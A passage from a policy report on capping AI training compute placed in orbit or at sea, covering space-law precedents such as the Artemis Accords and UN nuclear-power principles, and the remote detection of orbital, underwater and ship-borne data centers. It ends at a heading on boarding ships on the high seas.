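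| Companies | States answer for them | Not covered |
| Lunar resources | Common heritage under a future regime | Extraction is lawful |
| Checks | Visits after notice, then consultations | Shared information and workshops |

### China, Russia and a second lunar project

Russia has condemned the Accords as an attempt to write space law in America's favor. Media affiliated with the Chinese government have compared them to the way European colonists enclosed land. In 2021 Russia and China agreed to build an International Lunar Research Station, and they plan to have a basic version working by 2035. China has set up a cooperation organization for the station's partners. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) treats this organization as the equivalent of the Accords.

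Since 2011, an American law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, so signing the Artemis Accords would have brought China few of the benefits that other signatories get. The two groups overlap a little, since Thailand, Senegal and Serbia have all signed the Accords and joined the Chinese-led project.

### Must the strongest states write the rules?

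One explanation for why the Outer Space Treaty has fared better than the Moon Agreement is that rules for space work only when the states able to break them write them. The superpowers negotiated the treaty's main terms, and 118 states have joined it. The Moon Agreement binds 17 countries, none of which could build a lunar mine alone.

Helping to write a treaty does not guarantee that a state will join it. American diplomats helped draft the Moon Agreement and accepted the text in committee, but opponents at home then stopped the United States from joining. The Artemis Accords have 78 signatures, but this does not prove that they work, because no signatory has yet had to give up something valuable on the Moon to comply. The Accords mainly show that a leading state can win support for rules it already likes, especially when it offers seats in a popular program.

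An AI cap would depend even more on the strongest states joining. If every country except the United States joined a cap on training in orbit, SpaceX could still build its satellites in Texas, launch them on its own rockets and register them in the United States. But SpaceX would have strong reasons to fight American membership. It would also be a stronger opponent than the L5 Society, a small group defending an industry that did not exist, because SpaceX already dominates the satellite business and the US government depends on its rockets.

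American negotiators would therefore probably try to protect Starmind, perhaps by accepting a limit on training in orbit but not on the number of chips, even though a training limit is harder to check. The United States also may not sign anything binding. In the United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of a 2026 meeting on space law, a speaker who was apparently the American delegate said no further legally binding agreements on space were needed.

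### Rules that leave a rival outside

Critics of the Accords instead conclude that rules written by the leading state entrench its position. Aaron Boley and Michael Byers, two Canadian researchers, warned in the journal *Science* in 2020 that if many countries accepted the Accords, the American interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty could prevail. They urged governments to negotiate on space mining through the UN. Frans von der Dunk, the space lawyer who proposed a genuine-link rule for satellites, likewise thinks the Accords strengthen the American view that each state may authorize private mining, over the competing view that only an international regime could do so.

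Any country may sign the Artemis Accords, and many with no stake in lunar mining have done so, which weakens the charge that the Accords are exclusionary. They may still entrench the American reading of space law, because each new signature adds to the state practice that Washington can cite in its favor, even though the signatories had little say in the text.

The alternative that Boley and Byers prefer is slow. In February 2026, the United States objected to the term "developing countries" in the UN space committee's scientific and technical subcommittee and proposed "countries in special situations" instead. China resisted the change, and the full committee could not agree on any of several substitutes when it met later in the year, according to the Secure World Foundation. The committee is unlikely to agree on a limit for AI training if it cannot agree on terminology.

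An AI cap could do more than the Accords to lock in the advantage of the states that write it. Companies that had already trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP could keep using them unless the agreement also restricted their use, while newcomers could never legally catch up. If the United States and its allies wrote such a cap without China, China could reasonably see it as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

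China's absence would harm a cap on AI computing more than it harms the Artemis Accords. The Accords' signatories can coordinate their own landings and share their own data whether or not China takes part. A cap would fail if China stayed out and trained models above the limit, because the members would then have a strong reason to leave.

The Seabed Treaty suggests a way to meet both concerns. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together, so neither could dismiss it as the other's project, and then revised it to satisfy smaller states. The United States and China could draft a cap on AI computing the same way.

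Smaller states would probably want something in return for giving up large training runs, and Scher and colleagues propose access to AI infrastructure. Washington and Beijing would accept a fixed amount of computing time for each member more easily than a general promise to share the benefits of AI fairly. Such a promise would raise the same objection that kept the United States out of the Moon Agreement.

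## Can non-binding UN principles restrain a technology in orbit?

Governments that will not sign a binding limit on orbital computing might still accept principles, which nobody has to ratify. The UN General Assembly adopted such principles for satellite television in 1982, for remote sensing (observing the Earth from orbit) in 1986 and for nuclear power sources in 1992. The nuclear principles are the closest precedent for a compute cap, because they restrict what hardware a satellite may carry and when the operator may switch it on.

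### Consensus and the turn to resolutions

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has worked by consensus since 1962, so a text passes only if no member objects. The Soviet Union had boycotted an earlier version of the committee because Western states and their allies could outvote it. The current committee began serious work only after its members agreed to aim for decisions without voting.

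Consensus was easier to reach when the Committee drafted the Outer Space Treaty, because it had only 28 members. It now has 110, and they often have to water down a text before everyone will accept it, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026).

The Committee drafted five treaties, ending with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which few states joined. It then turned to General Assembly resolutions, which are only recommendations. An encouraging precedent was the December 1963 declaration on the use of space, listed in ESA's *Declarations and Legal Principles*. Most of the declaration's content became binding four years later in the Outer Space Treaty.

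### Television and pictures of the Earth

In the 1970s engineers expected satellites to broadcast directly to home antennas in other countries. The Soviet Union and many developing countries wanted to require the receiving government's consent. The United States and its allies objected that this would let governments censor foreign broadcasts. The Committee could not reach consensus, so supporters of the consent rule took their text to the General Assembly, where it needed only a majority.

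The UN General Assembly adopted its principles on direct television broadcasting by satellite in December 1982, by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and Japan voted against them. The principles ask a state planning a satellite broadcasting service to notify the receiving countries, consult any that request it, and start broadcasting only on the basis of agreements. In the 1990s, commercial satellite channels spread across Europe and Asia without the agreements the principles called for.

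The remote-sensing principles of 1986 passed without a vote because both sides gave something up. Developing countries had wanted control over images of their territory, which might reveal minerals or the state of their crops. The principles gave them no veto, but they give a country access to images of its own territory on a non-discriminatory basis and at a reasonable cost. A 1992 American law made providing similar access a condition of commercial licenses. The principles cover only uses such as managing resources and protecting the environment, so they don't apply to spy satellites.

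| | Television, 1982 | Remote sensing, 1986 | Nuclear power, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 107 votes to 13 | Without a vote | Without a vote |
| Main request | Get the receiving country's agreement | Give countries access to images of themselves | Use reactors only where needed, and publish a safety assessment |
| Later practice | Broadcasters mostly ignored it | The United States put it in licenses | No known reactor has operated in Earth orbit since |

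### A reactor falls on Canada

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet satellite that tracked warships by radar. It had to fly low to pick up the echoes, and large solar panels would have dragged it down, so it carried a small reactor with about 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At the end of such a mission, controllers normally sent the reactor to a much higher orbit. They lost control of Cosmos 954 before they could do this, and it broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978.

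Canadian and American teams searched about 124,000 square kilometers, much of it frozen. They recovered only about 0.1 percent of the reactor's fuel. Nearly all the fragments they found were radioactive, and a few could have killed someone who stayed close to them. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it before the crash and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor.

Canada then pressed the Committee for rules on nuclear power in space, and the negotiations took 14 years. Benko, Gruber and Schrogl (1993) record that the Committee reached consensus in June 1992 and the General Assembly adopted the text that December. They consider the text the first explicit international recognition that radioactivity in space needed regulation.

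### What the nuclear principles require

The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992) state that some missions need nuclear power because it is compact and lasts a long time. Principle 3 limits nuclear power to missions that cannot reasonably use another source of energy. Reactors would be hard to justify under this test for a solar-powered constellation such as Starmind, but the launching state decides what is reasonable.

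The principles allow a reactor to operate on an interplanetary mission, in a "sufficiently high orbit", or in low Earth orbit if the operator later moves it to a sufficiently high one. They define such an orbit by how long the reactor will stay up rather than by altitude. Its fission products, the fragments of split atoms, must have time to decay to roughly the radioactivity of the remaining heavy elements, such as uranium. Two important fission products, cesium-137 and strontium-90, lose half their radioactivity about every 30 years, so about a thousandth is left after 300 years. The orbit must also keep the risk of collision low.

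Reactors may use only highly enriched uranium as fuel. The operator may not start a chain reaction until the reactor reaches its operating orbit or leaves for another planet. Unused uranium is only weakly radioactive, so an accident during launch would spread much less radiation than a crash after the reactor had been running. The design must prevent an accidental chain reaction even if the rocket explodes or the reactor falls into water.

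The principles have a separate rule for radioisotope generators, which produce electricity from the heat of decaying material, usually plutonium-238. Missions leaving Earth's gravity may use them. Missions in Earth orbit may too, if the operator stores the generators in a high orbit afterward. Their containers must survive re-entry, because the material is already radioactive at launch.

Principle 4 requires a thorough safety assessment, which the launching state must publish before each launch. If a satellite malfunctions and radioactive material may fall to Earth, Principle 5 requires the state to warn the countries concerned and the UN secretary-general. The warning must include the predicted path and the type and amount of fuel, and the state must update it frequently. Other principles cover help with the cleanup and compensation for its cost.

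### Did states comply?

No state is known to have operated a reactor in Earth orbit since 1992, but the principles did little to bring this about. The Soviet Union launched its last reactor-powered radar satellite in 1988, and the United States launched its only orbital reactor in 1965. The European Space Agency's annual report on the space environment (ESA, 2026) attributes the decline since the 1980s to safety concerns. It counts 88 objects connected with nuclear power that have entered Earth orbit, of which 20 have come back down.

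Radioisotope missions are a better test. The United States published safety studies before launching Cassini to Saturn in 1997 and several later probes, but American environmental law and White House procedures already required such reviews.

Russia's Mars 96 probe was the first serious test of the rules on re-entry. It carried about 200 grams of plutonium and failed just after launch in November 1996. American trackers first warned that it would come down near Australia, then concluded that it had probably fallen about a day earlier near Chile and Bolivia. The duty to share information was little help because nobody had followed the right object. No one is known to have recovered the plutonium.

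When the principles were adopted, the United States did not block consensus but said it would keep using its own safety methods, which it considered technically better. Under the text, the Committee was to reopen the principles for revision within two years, but it has never revised them. Instead, it worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a broader safety framework, adopted in 2009. UNOOSA's *Nuclear Power Sources* describes the framework as voluntary guidance that is not legally binding.

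Current reactor plans depart from the 1992 principles, which allow only highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel. NASA and the US Department of Energy aim to have a reactor ready for the Moon by 2030, and NASA's concept has relied on low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to turn into a bomb. A 2019 presidential memorandum required the president's approval to launch a reactor with any other fuel. American policy therefore discourages the fuel that the principles require, because of a valid concern about weapons that the negotiators did not anticipate.

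The principles also cover only electric power for purposes other than propulsion, from systems broadly like those in use in 1992. A government can argue that a nuclear rocket, or even a large lunar reactor, falls outside them. A limit on AI chips would become outdated much faster, because an operator could comply with a cap on the number of chips while replacing them with faster ones.

Compliance is easier to check for orbiting reactors than for AI chips, because a running reactor emits gamma rays that other satellites can detect. In the 1980s Solar Max, an American satellite that studied the Sun, accidentally detected them from Soviet reactors. American and Soviet scientists proposed a ban on orbiting reactors in 1988, partly because outsiders could tell when one was running.

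### From debris guidelines to licenses

Voluntary rules on space debris have had more influence because governments wrote them into satellite licenses. In 2002 a group of space agencies published guidelines recommending that satellites stay in low Earth orbit for no more than 25 years after their missions. The UN committee issued its own debris guidelines in 2007. The FCC later shortened the limit to five years for satellites it licenses, according to Advanced Television's *ESA*.

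A license gives a regulator power over a company, which a UN guideline does not. In 2023 the FCC fined the satellite broadcaster Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite well below the disposal orbit it had promised to reach. American rules can also affect foreign operators. The FCC (2024) considered SpaceX's request to clarify how the agency's debris rules apply to foreign-licensed satellites whose operators want to serve American customers.

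Compliance is improving but uneven. Some satellites fly so low that the thin atmosphere brings them down in time without any action by the operator, so ESA reports results separately for those that have to maneuver. Among these, the share that met the 25-year limit ranged from 5 to 85 percent over the past decade and trended upward. For the five-year limit, the range was 5 to 65 percent. Controlled re-entries of rocket stages rose from 10 percent to more than 65 percent over the decade.

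It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the rules caused. ESA links part of it to large constellations, which often use low orbits. Almost 90 percent of constellation satellites would naturally meet the 25-year limit. Operators also have a commercial reason to avoid collisions in the orbits they use. Even the improved rates are too low, because ESA estimates that if current trends continue, the long-term risk from debris will be four times its target level.

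The rules may also fail at the scale of orbital computing. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, point out that a risk acceptable for one satellite adds up across a constellation. Even if 99 percent of a million satellites left orbit successfully, 10,000 would not, which is more than half the number of satellites in orbit at the end of 2025.

A computing limit for each satellite would have the same weakness. Twenty-six satellites with 15 H100s each would each be below the proposed threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Together they would have the 390 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, if the links between them were fast enough. A regulator would need to know which satellites could work together and add up their capacity.

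### Did the Committee discuss orbital data centers in 2026?

Orbital data centers were a minor topic at the Committee's session in June 2026, raised mainly as a problem for astronomy. UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists a side event, organized by Spain, on how the data centers might affect dark and quiet skies. Chile and three astronomy organizations submitted a paper on authorizing large constellations and "other novel space infrastructures". No listed meeting or paper is about limiting what the computers may do, although delegates may have raised the subject in speeches.

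Martinez reports that the Committee could not agree even on its own report or an agenda for 2027, and left it to Italy, the chair, to seek agreement on the agenda by October. A shortage of UN funds had cut the session to seven days.

New principles are still possible. In April 2026 a working group was drafting some on space mining and hoped for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). But a speaker at the same session, apparently the American delegate, wanted proposals for new work to stay within the Committee's mandate, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States could argue that AI training falls outside that mandate.

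### Principles for computing in orbit

The easiest rule to agree on would be a declaration before launch. Each state would publish the satellite's links to other satellites and the company that operates it, along with the chip details that a cap could add to the UN register. The Committee could build on a consultation that UNOOSA lists for June 2026, on sharing information under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. The Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) proposes using that article to declare novel space technologies.

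Some of this information would need updating more often than the rest. The number of chips on a satellite rarely changes after launch, but its owner might sell it, and the program running on the chips can change within minutes. The Secure World Foundation (2026) makes a similar distinction in a statement on tracking data and suggests faster systems for information that changes often. An annual UN declaration could cover chips and owners, but it would be too infrequent to follow training runs.

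Companies might accept such declarations if their competitors had to make them too. At a panel in July 2026, Starcloud's chief technology officer said the company would support a review of all orbital data-center proposals together, according to the Secure World Foundation's *An Initial Conversation* (2026). But the panel was about space safety, and companies might object to revealing details of their computers.

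To make declarations compulsory, governments would have to write them into national licenses, and in the United States the FCC may lack the authority to do so. Shi and Christensen report that leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties accused the FCC of overstepping its powers even on space safety. The Commerce Department's proposed certification process for new kinds of space activity would be voluntary. Congress would probably have to give one of these agencies explicit power to ask what a satellite's chips were computing.

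Non-binding principles could not enforce a cap on AI training. A government could leave its military satellites out of the declarations, and no other state would have a right to inspect them. Partial compliance would also help much less than it does with space debris. Every satellite that leaves orbit on time lowers the risk of a collision, even if other operators break the rules, but a single forbidden training run could defeat a cap.

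The negotiations might also take too long. The UN adopted the nuclear principles 14 years after the crash in Canada. If governments began work on computing now and took as long, they would finish in 2040, the FCC's deadline for SpaceX to have all one million satellites in orbit.

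## Can computing facilities at sea and in orbit be detected from a distance?

Any limit on computing at sea or in orbit, binding or not, depends on whether other governments can discover undeclared facilities. Those governments have to find a facility, recognize it as a computing site, and learn what its chips are doing. Finding one is fairly easy in orbit but can be very hard under water. Learning what the chips are doing is hard in both places.

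### The promise not to hide

Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, point out that states monitor each other constantly, whether or not they have a treaty to check. The United States and the Soviet Union gave this monitoring a legal footing in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of checking compliance without access to the other side's territory.

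Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, reproduced in *SALT I* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union would each use their own national technical means, mainly satellites, radars and listening posts, to check each other's compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded the checking, although neither had to change its current construction practices. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contains similar promises. The Soviet Union therefore could not lawfully blind an American spy satellite or roof over a missile silo to hide it from one.

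Members of a compute cap could easily promise not to jam or dazzle each other's sensors, but a ban on concealment would be harder to write. A server module 35 meters under water is already out of sight, unlike a missile silo, which is visible until someone covers it. The module's owner could say that the water was for cooling, and an owner who already built that way could also cite an exception like the one in the Interim Agreement. The drafters would probably have to require owners to declare every submerged site and treat any undeclared one as concealed.

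National technical means also leave most countries dependent on a few. Dorn, a Canadian doctoral student and peace campaigner, complained in *PAXSAT* (1987) that the superpowers kept accusing each other of breaking treaties and no third party could check. The problem remains in space, where only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. If the United States claimed that a Chinese satellite was running a forbidden training job, most countries in an agreement to cap AI computing would have little evidence of their own.

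### How big and bright is a half-megawatt satellite?

To reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month, a developer would need about 390 H100 chips and half a megawatt. A satellite would get that power from sunlight, and the chips would turn nearly all of it into heat. In a vacuum the satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, so the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the size of the radiator:

P = εσAT⁴

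Here P is the radiated power, A is the radiating area and T is the temperature in kelvins. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, and σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A surface with an emissivity of 0.9 at 300 K (27 °C) radiates 413 watts per square meter. Radiating half a megawatt therefore requires about 1,200 square meters, a square 35 meters on a side. A flat panel that radiates from both faces could be half that size.

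This simple estimate ignores the heat that a radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, but a more detailed model gives nearly the same answer. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that one megawatt requires 2,500 square meters of radiator, or 1,250 for half a megawatt. An operator could shrink the radiator to about 650 square meters by running it hotter, at 350 K, but it would still give off the same half megawatt.

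The solar array would be larger. Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square meter, so panels that convert 25 percent of it to electricity would have to cover about 1,470 square meters to produce half a megawatt. Turyshev's model implies about 2,800 square meters because it also allows for wear, losses and recharging batteries after the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow. The International Space Station's original arrays cover about 2,500 square meters.

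People could see a satellite with 1,470 square meters of solar panels without a telescope. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, estimates the brightness of orbital data centers by scaling up from Starlink satellites, which have about 105 square meters of solar panels and are just too faint for the naked eye. Marcy estimates that a 5-gigawatt station with an array four kilometers across would outshine Venus. By the same method, the 1,470-square-meter array would be 14 times as bright as a Starlink satellite, or about as bright as a faint star in a dark sky. The estimate assumes that the owner limits reflections as carefully as SpaceX does.

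### What can trackers and cameras resolve?

The American Space Fence radar, in operation since 2020, tracks objects less than 10 centimeters across in low orbit, according to the Netherlands Space Office's *SSA for Verification*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry. Radar needs 16 times as much power to detect the same object at twice the distance, so trackers rely on telescopes for high orbits, and these need darkness and clear skies. Lasers can measure a satellite's position about ten times more precisely than radar, but they may dazzle or damage its sensors, and its owner could mistake the measurement for an attack.

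Tracking still has gaps. The US military publishes the orbits of nearly all satellites except some of its own, and Marcy notes that many secret military satellites are missing from catalogues. Patton and Podvig explain that most networks also temporarily lose a satellite when it maneuvers. Neither gap would hide a half-megawatt satellite for long.

An observer needs a picture to recognize a satellite as a data center. Some satellites built to photograph the ground can also photograph other satellites. In December 2025 the American company Vantor used one to photograph a damaged Starlink satellite from 241 kilometers away, at a resolution of 12 centimeters. At that resolution, a radiator 35 meters wide would span about 290 pixels. The observer could measure the solar array and radiators to estimate the satellite's power, then look for a large antenna or a powerful electric engine that might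 account for that power. If the satellite had neither, computing would be a reasonable guess.

Infrared sensors can also detect satellites in the Earth's shadow, where ordinary telescopes cannot. The Netherlands Space Office says they can detect the heat of an engine firing, but are expensive because the sensor must stay very cold. Their images are also blurrier. A radiator at 300 K glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, some 20 times that of visible light, so a telescope of the same size would resolve details of about 2.5 meters instead of 12 centimeters. That is still enough to pick out a warm panel 35 meters wide.

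Such a picture might show whether the chips were on. If they stopped, the radiator would cool, although the satellite as a whole would give off about as much heat as before because the unused energy would stay in the solar array as heat. A government could prove that its satellites were idle by letting other countries observe that the radiators stayed cold. Patton and Podvig propose similar demonstrations for nuclear weapons, such as placing barriers outside a storage bunker so that other countries can confirm by satellite that nobody has moved the barriers. A warm radiator would show only that something on board was using power.

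### PAXSAT and the inspectors in orbit today

In the 1980s, Canada's External Affairs department commissioned Spar Aerospace, a Canadian space company, to study satellites dedicated to inspection. PAXSAT A, described in Spar's report *PAXSAT 'A'* (1985), would have approached other satellites to look for weapons, while PAXSAT B would have counted tanks and other equipment on the ground. Several countries would have shared the satellites, in a smaller version of a 1978 French proposal for an international monitoring agency.

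Dorn reports that PAXSAT would have used radar as well as visible-light and infrared cameras. The study concluded that countries other than the superpowers had the necessary technology and could determine a satellite's type with considerable certainty. Dorn thought PAXSAT A could help check the Outer Space Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned missile defenses based in space. But no treaty banned all weapons in space, and governments had not settled who would receive the data. Canada never built either satellite.

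PAXSAT A relied on the connection between what a satellite does and how it looks. For example, a laser weapon needs a large mirror and a lot of power. The same approach could identify an orbital data center by its radiators, but could not determine what the data center was computing.

Several countries now have satellites that can inspect others up close. The United States has operated a group of inspection satellites near geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, since 2014. In 2024 a spacecraft from the Japanese company Astroscale came within about 15 meters of a discarded rocket stage. Technology is no longer the main obstacle to a system like PAXSAT, but the political obstacles may be worse. Patton and Podvig warn that a weapon designed to ram satellites could look like an inspection satellite, so a real inspection could alarm the owner of the satellite being inspected. A cap that relied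 on close inspections would need rules on advance notice and on how near an inspection satellite may come.

### Many ordinary satellites

A developer could avoid building anything conspicuous by dividing the computing among smaller facilities. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, compares one giant structure with a constellation of small satellites. The single structure would have a simpler internal network, but one failure could disable it, and it would be hard to move out of the way of debris. A constellation could keep working after losing a satellite. Even companies with nothing to hide would therefore tend to choose the constellation, which is harder to verify.

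NSDPI assumes that a current Starlink satellite has 27 kilowatts of power. Nineteen such satellites would together have about half a megawatt, and more than 10,000 Starlink satellites are already in orbit. An observer could count and photograph all 19 but might have no reason to think they were working together. A laser beam between two satellites is narrow, so an observer outside it cannot read the data or easily measure how much is being sent.

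Tracking data would reveal satellites flying in close formation, a clue that they may be computing together. NSDPI expects linked computing satellites to fly perhaps only hundreds of meters apart. But developers are also improving distributed training methods, in which groups of chips exchange results less often and can be much farther apart. If those methods work well enough in orbit, the satellites could keep ordinary spacing, and tracking data would not reveal which ones were working together.

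### Warm water is a poor clue

Infrared cameras are much less helpful at sea because water carries heat away. Suppose a sunken data center releases 10 megawatts into a current that is 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep and moves at 10 centimeters per second. The current brings 100 cubic meters of water past the site every second. Warming a cubic meter of seawater by one degree Celsius takes about 4 million joules, so the temperature rises by

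10,000,000 ÷ (100 × 4,000,000) = 0.025 °C

or roughly 0.02 °C. A half-megawatt cluster would warm the same flow by about a thousandth of a degree. Natural surface temperatures vary by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in fairly steady parts of the ocean.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is the most detailed published study of the problem, but it considers a far larger site, with 100,000 H100s about 35 meters down drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. By its calculations, a current of only 0.17 meters per second could keep even a densely packed 200-megawatt site within 0.3 °C of its surroundings, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a still lake in summer, a 150-megawatt site could warm the surface layer by about 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect. By the same calculation, a 10-megawatt site would warm it by only 0.16 °C.

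Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometers, but the plant produced about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface. Smaller or deeper discharges would be harder to detect, and newer cameras do not solve this problem. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, can distinguish details of 3.5 meters, but it lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to correct for water vapor in the air and measure sea temperature accurately.

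### Listening for servers

Sound travels farther than heat. A large submerged site would probably need electrical transformers, which hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, or 100 to 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could detect their 100,000-chip site from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Near a foreign coast, the device would usually have to be inside the 22-kilometer territorial sea, where the coastal state could object to it or remove it. The US Navy's old network for detecting submarines across hundreds of kilometers works badly here because it relies on sound channeled through deep water.

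Their site consists of 75 to 100 modules, and a small cluster would fit in one. Applying their formula to a single module gives a detection range of 150 meters to 3 kilometers. The estimate is rough, but at that range searchers would need a good idea of where to look.

A hum would also not identify its source, since wind farms, ships and oil platforms make the same one. A robot submarine with side-scan sonar could map the seabed and show whether a row of cylinders was there. But the submarine would be noisy enough for an alert navy to detect, and its sonar could not show the chips inside the cylinders.

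### Cables, ships and repairs

Construction of a large underwater site would be easier to detect than the site itself. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large site needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions. If one switched off its transmitter, radar satellites could still detect it, and analysts could notice that it wasn't broadcasting. Satellites can also monitor the few shipyards able to build large pressure-resistant hulls. This monitoring would miss a cable laid before the agreement began, or one that appeared to serve a wind farm.

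Repairs could also reveal an underwater facility. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians on land often fix such faults by reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fiber. Under water, the owner would need many spares or regular visits by ship, and Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably detect the visits. They conclude that a state wanting to hide 100,000 chips would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

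That conclusion is convincing for 100,000 chips, but a cluster of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A cluster of 390 chips would take a month to do the same and give observers far less to see. At the same rate of faults, it would have about six interruptions in that month, which an operator could probably handle with spare chips and restarts. Its half-megawatt demand would not require a cable as large as the study considers, and a nearby wind farm or oil platform might supply the power.

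On the open ocean, where the water is too deep for most fixed structures, the cluster would probably float. Radar satellites can see a barge or ship in any weather, so the difficulty would be recognizing that it holds a computing cluster. A 50-megawatt cluster running on diesel would burn more than 200 tonnes of fuel a day, and one that stayed in place would need tankers to refuel it. A half-megawatt cluster of 49 servers would burn only two or three tonnes a day. Large container ships already generate several megawatts, partly to run refrigerated containers, so nobody could detect those servers in the hold from the ship's fuel use or exhaust.

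### Training or everyday use?

Even if observers found a cluster and knew that it held AI chips, they would still have to determine whether it was being used for training or for inference, the everyday use of a finished model. Patton and Podvig consider it virtually impossible to verify an owner's description of a satellite, and the Netherlands Space Office says tracking can establish what happened in orbit but not why.

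Communications with the ground might help a little in identifying training runs. A satellite that answers users' questions has to exchange data with them all day, but one that is training a model can go for weeks without any contact. Training text of 5.5 trillion tokens takes up about 20 terabytes, which would fit on a few drives loaded before launch, and the operator needs to retrieve only the finished model. A satellite with a warm radiator and no radio traffic would therefore deserve attention. But satellites that analyze their own images also send little down, and an operator could disguise a training run by transmitting meaningless data.

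Patterns of power use might also help distinguish running models from training them, since demand for answers rises and falls with users' habits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that such measurements alone would work against a well-resourced state trying to cheat, but they are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an outside link too slow for the constant exchanges of a large training run. The outside link could still carry text to and from users, so the chips could run finished models. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing anyone's code.

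The proposal suits a limit on very large runs better than one at 10^24 FLOP. A single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, and newer chips would be faster. To enforce the lower limit, governments would have to make the groups much smaller or add instruments that record what the chips compute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of instrument whose readings analysts would compare with the work the chips' owner had declared. One would intercept the data passing between chips. The other would measure physical signs such as power use, but it still poses unsolved technical problems. Both would have to be next to the chips, so neither would help with a site that nobody had found.

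### How small a cluster can satellites find?

Scher and colleagues rate how well different methods would let other countries detect clusters of various sizes. Their ratings cover AI chips in general, most of which are on land.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
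| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically has an electrical substation, a large footprint and a clear heat signature. A cluster of 390 H100-equivalents is smaller than the sites for which satellites are rated somewhat useful, but larger than those for which they are rated no use. These ratings understate how easy it is to detect computing in orbit, because trackers can find even a spacecraft with one chip, though they may not know what it carries. The ratings are too optimistic for computing under water. Baker and colleagues, who consider thousands of chips running for months,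 write that supplementary methods such as satellite images would struggle to find underwater data centers.

Whistleblowing keeps its top rating even for clusters as small as 16 chips, because people have to buy, install and run them. That rating may be too high for a small cluster in a hull or a sunken module. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a few dozen servers might need only a small crew.

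Better algorithms will further shrink the facilities that need to be detected. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a developer who needs 390 H100s to get a result in a month would need 65 to do the same a year later and 11 the year after that. Eleven H100s are below the draft agreement's threshold of 16 and draw about 14 kilowatts. In orbit they would need about 40 square meters of solar panels, less than half the area on a Starlink satellite.

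Scher and colleagues concede that some of this progress might continue despite the draft's restrictions on research, although a small secret team might not be able to reproduce methods that large companies keep to themselves. Each time governments lowered the limit to keep up, the smallest forbidden cluster would be smaller and therefore harder to detect.

Remote sensing would be much better at detecting violations of a higher limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Training at that scale in a month would take about 39,000 H100s and 50 megawatts. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would permit runs 100 times larger than the draft does, but satellites could probably find a violator's site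 on land or in orbit, and might notice one being built at sea.

To enforce stricter limits, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and many small sites could train one model together. An inventory could show that 390 chips were missing before anyone found the ship carrying them.

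## Can chips bound for an offshore cluster be stopped on the high seas?

Even if inspectors knew 390 chips were missing and a navy found the ship carrying them, the navy would usually need the flag state's permission to board. Several treaties make that permission easier to get, and the UN Security Council can sometimes authorize boarding without it. But no existing rule clearly covers ordinary commercial chips.

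### When a warship may board without permission

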